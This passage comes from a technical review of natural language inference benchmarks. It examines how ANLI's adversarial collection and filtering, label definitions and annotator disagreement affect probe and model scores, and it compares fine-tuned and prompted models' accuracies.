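The filtered sets also ranked the models inconsistently. With strong adversaries, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45% on MNLI, so a few examples could change the order. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining examples may be so hard that most models are nearly guessing, which would explain the unstable rankings.

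When a tested model had the same pretrained weights as the adversary, it nearly always fell several places in the ranking and never rose, which noise doesn't explain. The exception was the weakest model, which was already ranked last. The copies used for filtering and testing had been fine-tuned separately, so their shared weaknesses must come largely from pretraining. This matters for probes, which also start from pretrained weights. AFLite also tended to keep examples on which annotators disagreed, so part of the difficulty may come from the labels.

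In a smaller analysis, Phang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI's development sets. On round 1, about half the models scored at chance, while the stronger ones did clearly better. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance, and RoBERTa-large scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion because only two of their models had served as adversaries.

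### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

ANLI's writers were trying to fool a model, and its test set keeps only their successes. Either the intent or the filtering could make the examples harder. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized question-answering study that can separate the two effects. Workers read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled a model.

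They then built test sets with the same number of questions per passage. The table gives the share of questions that each of two models answered exactly right. Both had trained on the same 23,100 older questions and none of the new ones.

| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Written with no model involved | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Written to fool BERT, and succeeded | 0.0% | 7.3% |

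The writers were trying to fool BERT, not RoBERTa, but RoBERTa's score still fell by about four points on their questions. It fell another 21 points when only the questions that fooled BERT were kept. With 1,130 questions in each set, the first drop is close to what chance could produce, while the second is far larger. At least in this comparison, most of the difficulty came from selecting questions that BERT got wrong.

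Some of the 21 points may reflect faulty questions. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a correct model appears to have made an error, so keeping only errors also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, whereas in ANLI people checked every example in the development and test sets. The 21 points therefore probably overestimate the effect of selection on a carefully checked dataset.

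Selection also changed what the test covered. The development set written with no model involved had 148 questions beginning with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample of questions written to fool BERT and only 50 among those that did fool it. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so questions about dates tended to drop out. Bowman and Dahl object more generally that filtering can remove skills a task requires just because the adversary model can already handle them. Obvious contradictions tend to drop out of ANLI for the same reason, so a low ANLI score is weak evidence that a model's vectors don't encode them.

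### Can an absolute score measure ability?

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are meaningless as measures of a model's ability. "Underclaiming" is Bowman's term for describing systems as less capable than they are. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Any model similar enough to it will also score badly, regardless of its ability.

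A person could also score 0% on a test built this way. Careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority label for good reasons, and a researcher could build a test from only the examples where one annotator disagreed. That annotator's score of 0% would not mean that they can't understand English.

Bowman found several papers that cited ANLI but overlooked how its examples had been selected. One cited it as evidence that language models don't take negation into account, without mentioning the selection.

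The argument is decisive for the adversary itself, since BERT would have scored 0.0% on round 1 however good it was. It is weaker for other models, whose scores depend on how much their errors overlap with the adversary's. If the errors overlapped only by chance, selection wouldn't lower these models' scores at all. Nikolaev and Padó didn't measure how much the errors of a fine-tuned RoBERTa overlap with those of a linear probe on OPT's vectors, so the overlap could be large or small.

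Nikolaev and Padó call ANLI "nearly completely opaque" to the vectors they probed. That fairly describes their scores on the test set, but it may be too pessimistic about all the examples people wrote for ANLI, since the models that the writers were trying to fool predicted the writer's label for about four in five of them.

Bowman treats comparisons between models as a separate question. They are safer when none of the models is related to the adversary, but they can still mislead, as C's win over B in the example above shows.

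### The case for adversarial tests

Every model that Phang and colleagues tested scored lower on ANLI than on MNLI. If ANLI captured only the quirks of BERT and RoBERTa, unrelated models should have scored about as well on both. Stronger models also generally scored higher on ANLI, as they should on a test of ability. Phang and colleagues consider adversarial datasets a viable way to make harder benchmarks, provided that researchers test a wide range of models and don't judge a dataset's difficulty by the adversary's score.

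ANLI's labels are also mostly sound. After verifiers had confirmed the labels, an expert examined 500 development examples from each round and flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

Training experiments provide further evidence that ANLI's examples involve real inference. Nie and colleagues replaced about 163,000 of the 943,000 training examples in SNLI and MNLI with examples from ANLI. RoBERTa's accuracy went from 93.2% to 93.3% on SNLI, stayed at 90.8% on matched MNLI, and rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on ANLI's first round. If ANLI's labels followed different rules from those of the older datasets, the swap should have lowered accuracy on SNLI and MNLI.

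Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data also raised its score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%, but barely changed its score on a similar test of negation. ANLI has many examples about dates and quantities, so it makes sense that numerical reasoning improved most.

Studies of other adversarial training data have had mixed results. Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on ordinary tests from other sources. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on questions written with no model involved, and by more than ten points on six of them.

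In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round of collection was too few. They ran 20 rounds of NLI collection on ten passages, with 550 new hypotheses per round. One group of workers tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third worked without a model. For the final test, eight researchers wrote about 1,000 hypotheses for the same passages without a model, so no example was selected because a model got it wrong.

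Wallace and colleagues found that data written without a model gave the best results after the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, data written against the updated model gave the best results, with 26% fewer errors than data written without a model. The best model reached 84.4% accuracy, and people reached 93.2%. None of the three kinds of data had a clear advantage on HANS or the mismatched half of MNLI, which use other premises. The results are therefore good evidence for collecting adversarial training data over many rounds on a fixed set of passages, but ANLI had only three rounds, with new passages each time.

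ANLI is a useful source of difficult examples, but an adversarial test score doesn't directly measure ability. Bowman and Dahl suggest using ordinary benchmarks for regular testing and holding occasional competitions to see how hard it is to fool each of several systems. The competitions would avoid ANLI's asymmetry because writers would target every system, not just one.

Keeping only the examples one model got wrong may affect other models more now than it did in 2019. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) cites *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which argues that models increasingly make the same errors.

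### Training a probe on one selection and testing it on another

The adversary model labeled most of ANLI's training examples correctly but none of its test examples, so a clue that a probe learned in training can stop working on the test set, or even point to the wrong label.

Suppose writers produce 1,000 hypotheses containing "not", of which 700 are contradictions and 300 are entailments. The adversary has learned to associate "not" with contradiction. It gets 90% of the contradictions right but only 60% of the entailments.

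| | Contradictions | Entailments | Share that are contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything written | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Adversary right (training) | 630 | 180 | 78% |
| Adversary wrong (test) | 70 | 120 | 37% |

A probe that learns to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction is right on 78% of the training examples and 37% of the test examples. It would have been right on 70% of all the examples the writers produced. The probe would do worse than guessing on the test even if the vectors represented negation perfectly.

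The real shift is milder, partly because ANLI's training set also contains thousands of examples the adversary model got wrong. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on ANLI's hypotheses alone. It scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the three test rounds, all above the 33% expected from guessing. Overall, then, clues learned from the training hypotheses still help predict the test labels, though some individual clues may reverse and others may be much weaker than in training.

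The balance of labels also differs between training and test data. With the neutral pairs removed, entailments make up 55% of ANLI's training pairs but 50% of its test pairs, and in round 2's training data they make up 59%. This could slightly bias the cosine probe towards entailment. The triplet probe is unaffected because every triplet contains one hypothesis of each kind. Nikolaev and Padó chose among five versions of each probe using the development set, whose examples were selected in the same way as the test set's, but that choice can't undo much of what a probe learned in training.

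A researcher could measure the effect of selection by holding out some of ANLI's training passages and testing the probe on their examples as well as on the test set. The held-out examples would match the test set in sources, typical length and collection process, but the adversary would have got most of them right. The difference between the two scores would show how much selection matters, though errors in the unchecked labels could also contribute to it.

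A fairer estimate for everything that people wrote than either score alone would weight the two scores by the number of examples behind each. The adversary got nearly nine examples right for every verified error. If a probe scored 75% on the examples the adversary got right and 60% on the verified errors, its weighted score would be 73%.

A researcher could also train a probe on MNLI and test it on Wallace and colleagues' hypotheses, comparing those written with a model to those written without one. Both sets use the same ten passages as premises, so differences in the premises' length or genre couldn't explain a gap between the two scores. But ten passages are very few, and a probe might do unusually well or badly on one of them.

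### Did the choice of adversaries favour decoders?

All of ANLI's adversaries were encoders, which may help explain why the decoders Nikolaev and Padó tested did better on ANLI than the encoders did. If BERT and RoBERTa err partly because their pretrained vectors lack some information, probes on those vectors should struggle with the same examples. Phang and colleagues' results support this, because models ranked lower when the filter used a model with the same pretrained weights, even when the two were fine-tuned separately.

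The ranking of encoders also fits this explanation. RoBERTa was the best encoder on MNLI's triplets and in the cosine test on SNLI. ELECTRA, which was not one of the adversary models, was the best encoder on ANLI with both probes. This is weak evidence, because the ANLI triplet scores are noisy and which of the two encoders did better also varied across the other datasets.

T5 is the main evidence against the explanation, because none of the T5 models beat chance on ANLI even though T5 was never an adversary. ELECTRA also trailed the best decoder by five points in the cosine test. The explanation could still hold if ELECTRA and the encoder half of T5 resemble BERT closely enough to share its errors. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, keeping only the questions BERT got wrong lowered RoBERTa's score by 21 points and BERT's by 30. But the largest DeBERTa models are encoders too, and they beat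 chance on the rounds that people wrote against RoBERTa.

BERT and RoBERTa probes could share the adversaries' weaknesses and still score about 50%, even though the adversaries scored below chance. The adversaries chose among three labels, while the probes choose only between entailment and contradiction. Nie and colleagues print ten entailments and contradictions as examples of successful attacks, and in six of them the adversary's wrong answer was neutral. Such an error doesn't imply that a probe without a neutral option would favour the wrong one of the other two labels.

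The choice of adversaries probably gave decoders some advantage, but it can't explain T5's scores and may well matter less than the decoders' much greater size. Splitting the existing cosine results by round would help show how much the choice matters. If it does matter, BERT should do relatively badly on round 1 and RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3. Round 1 has 667 test pairs and the other two have 1,465 between them, so the margins of error are about four and three points, and the split could detect only a large penalty.

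## What do the labels mean, and do people agree on them?

SNLI, MNLI and ANLI use the same three labels, but their writers followed different instructions, so a pair labelled a contradiction in one dataset might get a different label in another. People also disagree about which label fits many pairs. Both problems can lower a probe's score regardless of what the vectors contain, and they might affect ANLI more than the older datasets.

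### Contradiction in a photograph and in a passage

One SNLI pair has the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction. The sentences conflict only if they describe the same photograph, as SNLI's instructions told workers to assume. Otherwise, both could be true of different cars in different places.

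Bowman and colleagues knew that assuming two sentences describe the same event gives odd results outside image captions. Under that assumption, their sentences about a Supreme Court appointment and someone's lunch contradict each other. The same problem affects people and places. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York, and otherwise the pair is neutral. Captions make such cases easier because a worker who reads about a dog lying in the grass can assume it is the only dog in the picture.

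MNLI has no photographs, but its instructions for non-fiction were to write a sentence that was definitely incorrect about "the situation or event" in the premise, which again suggests a single event. Williams and colleagues expected this to cause trouble with abstract text and were surprised when it didn't. All five labels matched for 58.2% of the checked pairs, compared with 58.3% in SNLI. But Kalouli (2020), in *NLI Data and Annotation*, reports that SNLI and MNLI both have problems over whether two phrases refer to the same thing, as SICK does. The agreement figures are compatible with this, since about four pairs in ten had at least one label that differed from the others.

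ANLI's writers had to produce a hypothesis that was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage. This wording doesn't specify that the hypothesis and passage describe the same scene, but the passages often name their subjects. If a passage is about the journalist Roberto Javier Mora García, a hypothesis that names him is almost certainly about the same man. To be definitely incorrect, it has to conflict with something the passage states or implies about him.

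This difference probably makes SNLI easier for a probe that measures the distance between premise and hypothesis vectors. An SNLI hypothesis can be a contradiction just because it describes a different scene, and its vector will tend to be far from the premise's. ANLI's false hypotheses, like its true ones, usually stay on the passage's subject.

### Which logical relation fits SNLI?

In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested what the labels mean in logic by comparing three readings of them. In each reading, a premise-hypothesis pair is neutral if it is neither an entailment nor a contradiction.

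| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | *a* → *b* | *a* → ¬*b* |
| Strict conditional | □(*a* → *b*) | □(*a* → ¬*b*) |
| Existential import | ◇*a* ∧ □(*a* → *b*) | ◇*a* ∧ □(*a* → ¬*b*) |

The arrow means "if *a*, then *b*", which is false only when *a* is true and *b* is false. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", □ means "in every possible situation" and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation".

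The material conditional cannot define the labels, because it leaves no neutral pairs. If the premise is true, the pair is an entailment when the hypothesis is true and a contradiction when it is false. If the premise is false, the pair is both. The strict conditional allows neutral pairs because it must hold in every possible situation, but an impossible premise still entails and contradicts every hypothesis. Existential import adds the condition that the premise must be possible, which suits SNLI because its premises describe real photographs.

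The last two readings therefore differ only when a premise is impossible, but they still support different rules. Suppose *a* contradicts *b*. Under the strict conditional, *b* must also contradict *a*. Under existential import, *b* contradicts *a* only if *b* is possible, but *b* can never entail *a*.

Blanck and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based model on SNLI after replacing some of the training pairs with ones written by a language model. They then built new pairs by swapping premises and hypotheses, or by combining sentences from two related pairs. For cases where the trained model had labelled the original pairs correctly, they checked whether its labels for the new pairs followed each reading's rules. Predictions that follow only from existential import held in 95.6% to 99.9% of cases, compared with 74.3% to 99.5% for those that follow only from the strict conditional. They conclude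 that existential import fits better, though they could not completely separate the two readings.

However, the comparison favors existential import. Each prediction unique to it rules out only one of the three labels, while the strict conditional's two lowest scores come from predictions that allow only one label. For example, 79.5% of contradictions remained contradictions when swapped, as the strict conditional requires, while 99.6% did not become entailments, as existential import requires.

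The model labelled about 20% of the swapped contradictions neutral. Unclear reference is a likelier cause than existential import, which allows that label only if the original hypothesis describes something impossible, and most SNLI hypotheses describe ordinary scenes. Blanck and colleagues inspected 50 of these neutral cases. In 25 of them, the swapped premise mentioned, for example, "the man" and the hypothesis "a man", which makes it less clear that they are the same person. The same was true of only 8 of 50 cases that remained contradictions.

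The swapped pairs are also relevant to probes, because those in Nikolaev and Padó's study use measures that ignore the order of the two sentences. The model labelled 89.1% of swapped entailments neutral, so entailment in SNLI usually holds in only one direction, whereas contradiction is nearly symmetric. But these labels come from one trained model, not from people, and Blanck and colleagues didn't test ANLI.

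### Disagreement that more votes don't remove

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether people disagree only through carelessness, in which case collecting more labels would reveal the right one. The study used 100 short pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. About 50 people rated each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

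For each pair, the researchers fitted two models to most of the ratings: a single bell curve, and a mixture that could have several peaks. They then checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings. Random carelessness should spread ratings around one peak. Most pairs had one peak, but about 20% had a substantial second one, and the extra peaks generally helped to predict the held-out ratings. Readers of those pairs seem to fall into two groups with different interpretations. For one pair, the judgment depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful.

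*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels per pair. ChaosNLI includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI's development set and 1,599 from MNLI's, all chosen because only three of the original five labels agreed. Workers had to pass a test on easy examples, which about 40% failed, and the researchers kept using easy examples to check those who passed.

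Two SNLI pairs show why the number of votes matters. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. The larger vote seems to have corrected a mistake or a very loose standard. In the other pair, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The 100 new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral, so more votes are unlikely to produce a clear answer.

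Madaan and colleagues found that ChaosNLI's majority labels differ from the original labels for 32% of the pairs in its MNLI part and 25% in its SNLI part. ChaosNLI relabelled only the most disputed pairs, so these changes affect just 5.1% of MNLI's matched development set and 3.8% of SNLI's. Some of the changes may also come from the instructions given to ChaosNLI's workers. They saw the same "definitely correct" and "definitely incorrect" wording as ANLI's workers, and the short version of their instructions doesn't mention photographs.

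The majority isn't always clearly right, either. In one of Madaan and colleagues' examples, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's" and the hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best". MNLI's label is neutral, but the new vote was 66 for entailment, 32 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. Strictly, neutral is correct because there might have been a third campaign, but most readers evidently assumed there were only two.

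Llama 3.1 405B, a large decoder, also predicted entailment for that pair, so its answer is wrong according to MNLI's label. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of this model's MNLI errors and found some room for interpretation in every one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they report no matching count for pairs the model got right, and most sentences leave some room for interpretation.

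Under the new labels, the model's accuracy rose only from 64.0% to 69.7% on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and from 64.6% to 67.3% on the SNLI part. Nie, Zhou and Bansal also had a separate group of people label 200 pairs from each part, again with 100 votes per pair. This group's majority label matched the first group's on 86% of the MNLI pairs and 94% of the SNLI pairs. Disagreement among people therefore explains only some of the model's errors on these pairs.

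ChaosNLI is still in use. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a study of how to train language models on ambiguous labels, uses its SNLI and MNLI parts.

### The ceiling on a probe's score

A model that always chose the label most people prefer would be marked wrong wherever the dataset's label differs. Counting only the differences found in the relabelled pairs, its three-label accuracy could be at most about 96% on SNLI's development set and 95% on MNLI's. Any such differences among the pairs that ChaosNLI didn't cover would lower these limits further. A model could exceed them only by learning the original annotators' habits.

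Nikolaev and Padó's probes should have a higher ceiling because they leave out pairs labelled neutral, the label SNLI's annotators agreed on least. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

But leaving out these pairs doesn't remove every dispute about the neutral label. The headphones pair has a gold label of entailment, so a two-label test would keep it. This would probably have little effect on a triplet probe. Listening to music is at least compatible with wearing headphones, so the hypothesis should still be nearer to the premise than a contradictory one. It is a bigger problem for the cosine probe, which must place a pair that most people consider neutral on one side of a fixed threshold.

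Disputes between entailment and contradiction are worse for both probes, though they seem to be less common. Madaan and colleagues give an example from MNLI. The premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. The vote was 48 for entailment, 40 for contradiction and 12 for neutral, presumably because some took "sorry" as a real apology.

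How many bad labels would it take to explain ANLI's low scores? Suppose a probe has accuracy *s* when the labels are right, and a share *e* of the test labels are reversed at random. Its measured accuracy is then

*s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*.

The best triplet probe scored 0.939 on SNLI and 0.701 on ANLI. For reversed labels alone to cause that drop, *e* would have to be about 27%. If the probe instead got disputed triplets right half the time, more than half of ANLI's triplets would have to be disputed. The expert who examined ANLI's development examples flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. Even if all of those labels were reversed, the score would fall by less than 0.04.

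### Are ANLI's labels more disputed?

Keeping only the examples that are hard for a model can also concentrate disputed labels. When Phang and colleagues filtered SNLI and MNLI, the examples that remained had lower agreement among annotators than the full sets, and agreement generally fell further as the filtering model got stronger. The examples removed in the first pass had high agreement whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining examples were hard enough that people made mistakes, ambiguous, or mislabelled.

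Labels were also often disputed while ANLI was being collected. The adversary models' predictions differed from the writer's label on 18.54% of examples, but Nie and colleagues report that other people confirmed the writer's label in only about half of these cases. In SNLI, where no model was used to select examples, annotators failed to confirm the writer's label for just 8.8% of the checked pairs. The contrast is large, although the checking rules differed and ANLI's writers had a reason to try borderline hypotheses.

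The development and test sets contain only confirmed examples. This check is good at removing mistakes but much worse at removing real disagreement. Suppose a share *p* of people would choose the writer's label. An example passes if the first two verifiers both choose it, or if one of them does and a third person agrees, so the probability of passing is

*p*² + 2*p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*).

A pair like the one about the headphones, where only 7% of people accept the label, would pass about 1% of the time. A pair that divides people equally, like the one about the parachute, would pass half the time. ANLI's hypothesis that melee weapons are good for ranged combat passed with two verifiers choosing contradiction and one choosing neutral.

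Selection can therefore still raise the share of disputed pairs. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 written hypotheses, 100 divide people equally and 900 have a clear label. The adversary gets 50 of the disputed ones and 90 of the clear ones wrong. Verifiers confirm about 25 of those 50 disputed pairs and nearly all of those 90 clear ones. Disputed pairs then make up about 22% of the test set, compared with 10% of what people wrote.

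The length of ANLI's passages may add to the disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people the same inference as a pair of words, a pair of sentences, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. They expected context to reduce disagreement, but the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading more could explain some of this increase. Their measure of whether people split into distinct groups, which is less sensitive to fatigue, was almost the same for sentences and paragraphs.

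The expert's low figure suggests that the real share of disputed pairs in ANLI is well below 22%, but one linguist's opinion can't show how 100 people would vote. ChaosNLI includes no ANLI pairs. Researchers could collect 100 votes on each of a few hundred ANLI test pairs, then score the cosine probe on only the undisputed ones. If disputed labels are the main reason for the probe's low score on ANLI, its accuracy on the undisputed pairs should rise most of the way to its accuracy on MNLI.

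## Does the gap remain when models read both sentences together?

Nikolaev and Padó's probes had only one vector per text to work from. If that limit makes ANLI hard, the gap between ANLI and the older datasets should shrink when a model reads the premise and hypothesis as a single input. Among models that do so, the gap fell from about 37 points in 2019 to about 13 in 2025. Joint reading can't explain that drop, because the 2019 models also read both texts together.

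### Fine-tuned models

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. XLNet was the only one of the three that had not served as an adversary when ANLI was collected.

| Accuracy with three labels | SNLI | MNLI matched | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | ANLI overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4% | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 49.3% |
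| XLNet | 91.8% | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 55.1% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 55.0% |

The last column weights each round by its number of test examples. (For RoBERTa, the paper prints 53.7%, which doesn't match the model's scores on the three rounds.)

All three models score at least 34 points lower on ANLI than on either of the older datasets, even though they trained on ANLI. When Nie and colleagues added round 2's training examples, RoBERTa's score on that round rose from 19.3% to 44.3%, which is still only 11 points better than guessing.

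RoBERTa scores higher than XLNet on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI round 1, but lower on rounds 2 and 3, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa. The round 3 gap is 3.9 points, near the limit of what chance would easily explain with 1,200 examples. It suggests that examples chosen to fool one type of model can remain harder for that type even after it trains on thousands of similar ones.

Scores on MNLI have hardly changed since. Weller and colleagues report 90.8% for ModernBERT-large (a recent redesign of BERT), 91.7% for an extra-large DeBERTa and 91.8% for the largest encoder in their Ettin suite, which has a billion parameters. RoBERTa had already reached 91.0% with about a third as many parameters. Weller and colleagues didn't test these encoders on ANLI.

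There has been more progress on ANLI. Boufouss and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small decoder, as the text-based comparison for their system of simple facts. It scored 91.6% on SNLI and 60.6% on ANLI overall, with 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3% on the three rounds. It beat Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa by 8 points on round 2 and 11 points on round 3, but did slightly worse on round 1 and on SNLI. Some of its lead on the later rounds is probably because annotators wrote those examples to fool RoBERTa.

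Training details also affect ANLI scores a great deal. When Boufouss and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, it scored 58.0%, 35.9% and 35.7% on ANLI's three rounds, 9 to 16 points below the published figures. These are single runs, so small differences between models on ANLI are weak evidence that one is better.

### Prompted models up to 2024

Fine-tuning teaches a model patterns specific to a dataset along with the task. Prompting avoids most of this, but at first it worked badly. According to Madaan and colleagues, GPT-3 scored low on ANLI in 2020, and its developers concluded that NLI was difficult for general-purpose language models.

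Madaan and colleagues tested six newer decoders: three Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. All six were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. With no solved examples in the prompt, they did poorly on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI. A single example improved their scores sharply, three or four gave most of the improvement, and the scores levelled off at around ten.

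A model can't learn much about inference from one example, so the low scores without examples probably reflect confusion about the format or the labels. With examples, the larger models did far better than a fine-tuned BERT on round 3 of ANLI, but none exceeded 70%. On some of the other benchmarks, the best models reached 80% to 90%.

These models might have seen the test examples during training. To check for this, Madaan and colleagues calculated what share of each example's tokens belonged to an eight-token sequence that also occurred in the training data. They treated examples above a threshold as contaminated and compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the uncontaminated examples. The two were almost the same, so they concluded that contamination doesn't explain the high scores.

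That conclusion is less secure for ANLI. Nearly every ANLI example shared at least one sequence with the training data, probably because the passages come from public sources such as Wikipedia. At the strictest threshold, contamination did seem to raise scores, but too few clean examples remained to tell. The premise also makes up about five sixths of the words in an average ANLI example, so if the passage was already in the training data, a leaked hypothesis and label would barely raise the measured contamination. Madaan and colleagues ran the check on two models they trained themselves, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out contamination in Llama 3.1 or Mistral's models.

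### Scores from 2025 and 2026

A much smaller model has since broken the 70% ceiling. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*, tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of decoders trained to follow instructions, on all three datasets. They prompted each model to think step by step before giving a label and included no solved examples in the prompt.

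The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, using only the pairs from round 3 of ANLI that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had got wrong. Each model wrote several explanations and answers for each pair, and the training made the better-rewarded ones more likely.

| Accuracy with three labels | SNLI | MNLI mismatched | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | ANLI overall |
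|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 76.7% | 80.8% | 67.4% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, prompted | 81.2% | 82.4% | 73.2% | 63.9% | 56.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted | 85.0% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 70.8% | 66.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, further trained | 90.2% | 88.1% | 83.9% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.8% |

The prompted 32B model scores 13 points lower on ANLI than on SNLI or MNLI. The gap is larger for the 7B model, which scores 17 points lower on ANLI than on SNLI and 21 points lower than on MNLI.

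The researchers ran these models with their weights rounded to four bits to save memory. For the 7B model, they also tested the original weights, which scored about 5 points higher on each round of ANLI, 4 on SNLI and 3 on MNLI. The 32B model may therefore also score a little higher with its original weights, especially on ANLI.

Further training on ANLI raised the 32B model's score on SNLI by 5 points, as much as on ANLI. The training seems to have taught the model something general, perhaps how to draw the boundaries between labels. This kind of training often makes a model's reasoning much longer in mathematics, but here the length barely changed. Miralles-González and colleagues suggest that NLI may not benefit from longer reasoning.

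The gap between SNLI and ANLI scores is 24 points smaller for the prompted Qwen2.5 32B than for Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa. About 17 of those points come from Qwen2.5's higher score on ANLI. The other 8 or so come from its lower score on SNLI, whose clues RoBERTa had learned from the training set.

Another test in the same study supports this explanation. It uses SNLI pairs in which people rewrote the premise or the hypothesis, which makes clues in the hypothesis less useful. The prompted 32B model scored 77.4%, while the best RoBERTa result that Miralles-González and colleagues list is 67.1%. On ordinary SNLI, however, RoBERTa models lead by about 8 points. A fine-tuned model's gap between SNLI and ANLI therefore partly measures how much the clues help on SNLI.

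Contamination is a risk here too, and Miralles-González and colleagues warn that differences between model families may partly reflect memorisation. But SNLI is older than ANLI and at least as easy to find online, so if Qwen2.5 had memorised public test sets, it would probably score higher than 77% to 85% on SNLI.

Other recent tests cover one dataset each. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) prompted six decoders on round 3 of ANLI. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each label, then averages the three scores.

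| Macro-F1 on ANLI round 3 | No examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |

The figures in the right-hand column are slightly high because they are the best results from many combinations of the number and length of examples. The larger models still come close to Qwen2.5 32B's 66.1% accuracy on this round.

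*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested small decoders on MNLI. Gemma 2 9B scored 80.9%, Phi-4-mini 80.7%, Mistral 7B 72.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 68.9%. Phi-4-mini is in both studies, and its best macro-F1 is 80.6 on MNLI and 50.4 on round 3 of ANLI. The prompts differed, but this 30-point gap is similar to the 27-point gap for Qwen2.5 7B on the same two tests.

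Phi-4-mini also shows how fragile these scores can be. When Dikaios and colleagues gave it a single solved MNLI example, its answers collapsed into one label. It needed fifteen examples to reach 80.7%.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested seven open reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. The pairs in ChaosNLI were chosen because annotators disagreed about them, so the results can't be compared with scores on ANLI.

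The gap is therefore about 13 points for Qwen2.5, a capable open model of 2025. With 32 billion parameters, it is small by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current models probably have a smaller gap.

### Comparing these scores with the probes

The models in this section chose among three labels, and Nikolaev and Padó's probes between two, so the table gives accuracies rescaled for chance.

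| Rescaled accuracy | SNLI | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best triplet probes | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Best cosine probes | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on both texts | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted with both texts | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the probes never had to deal with neutral pairs.

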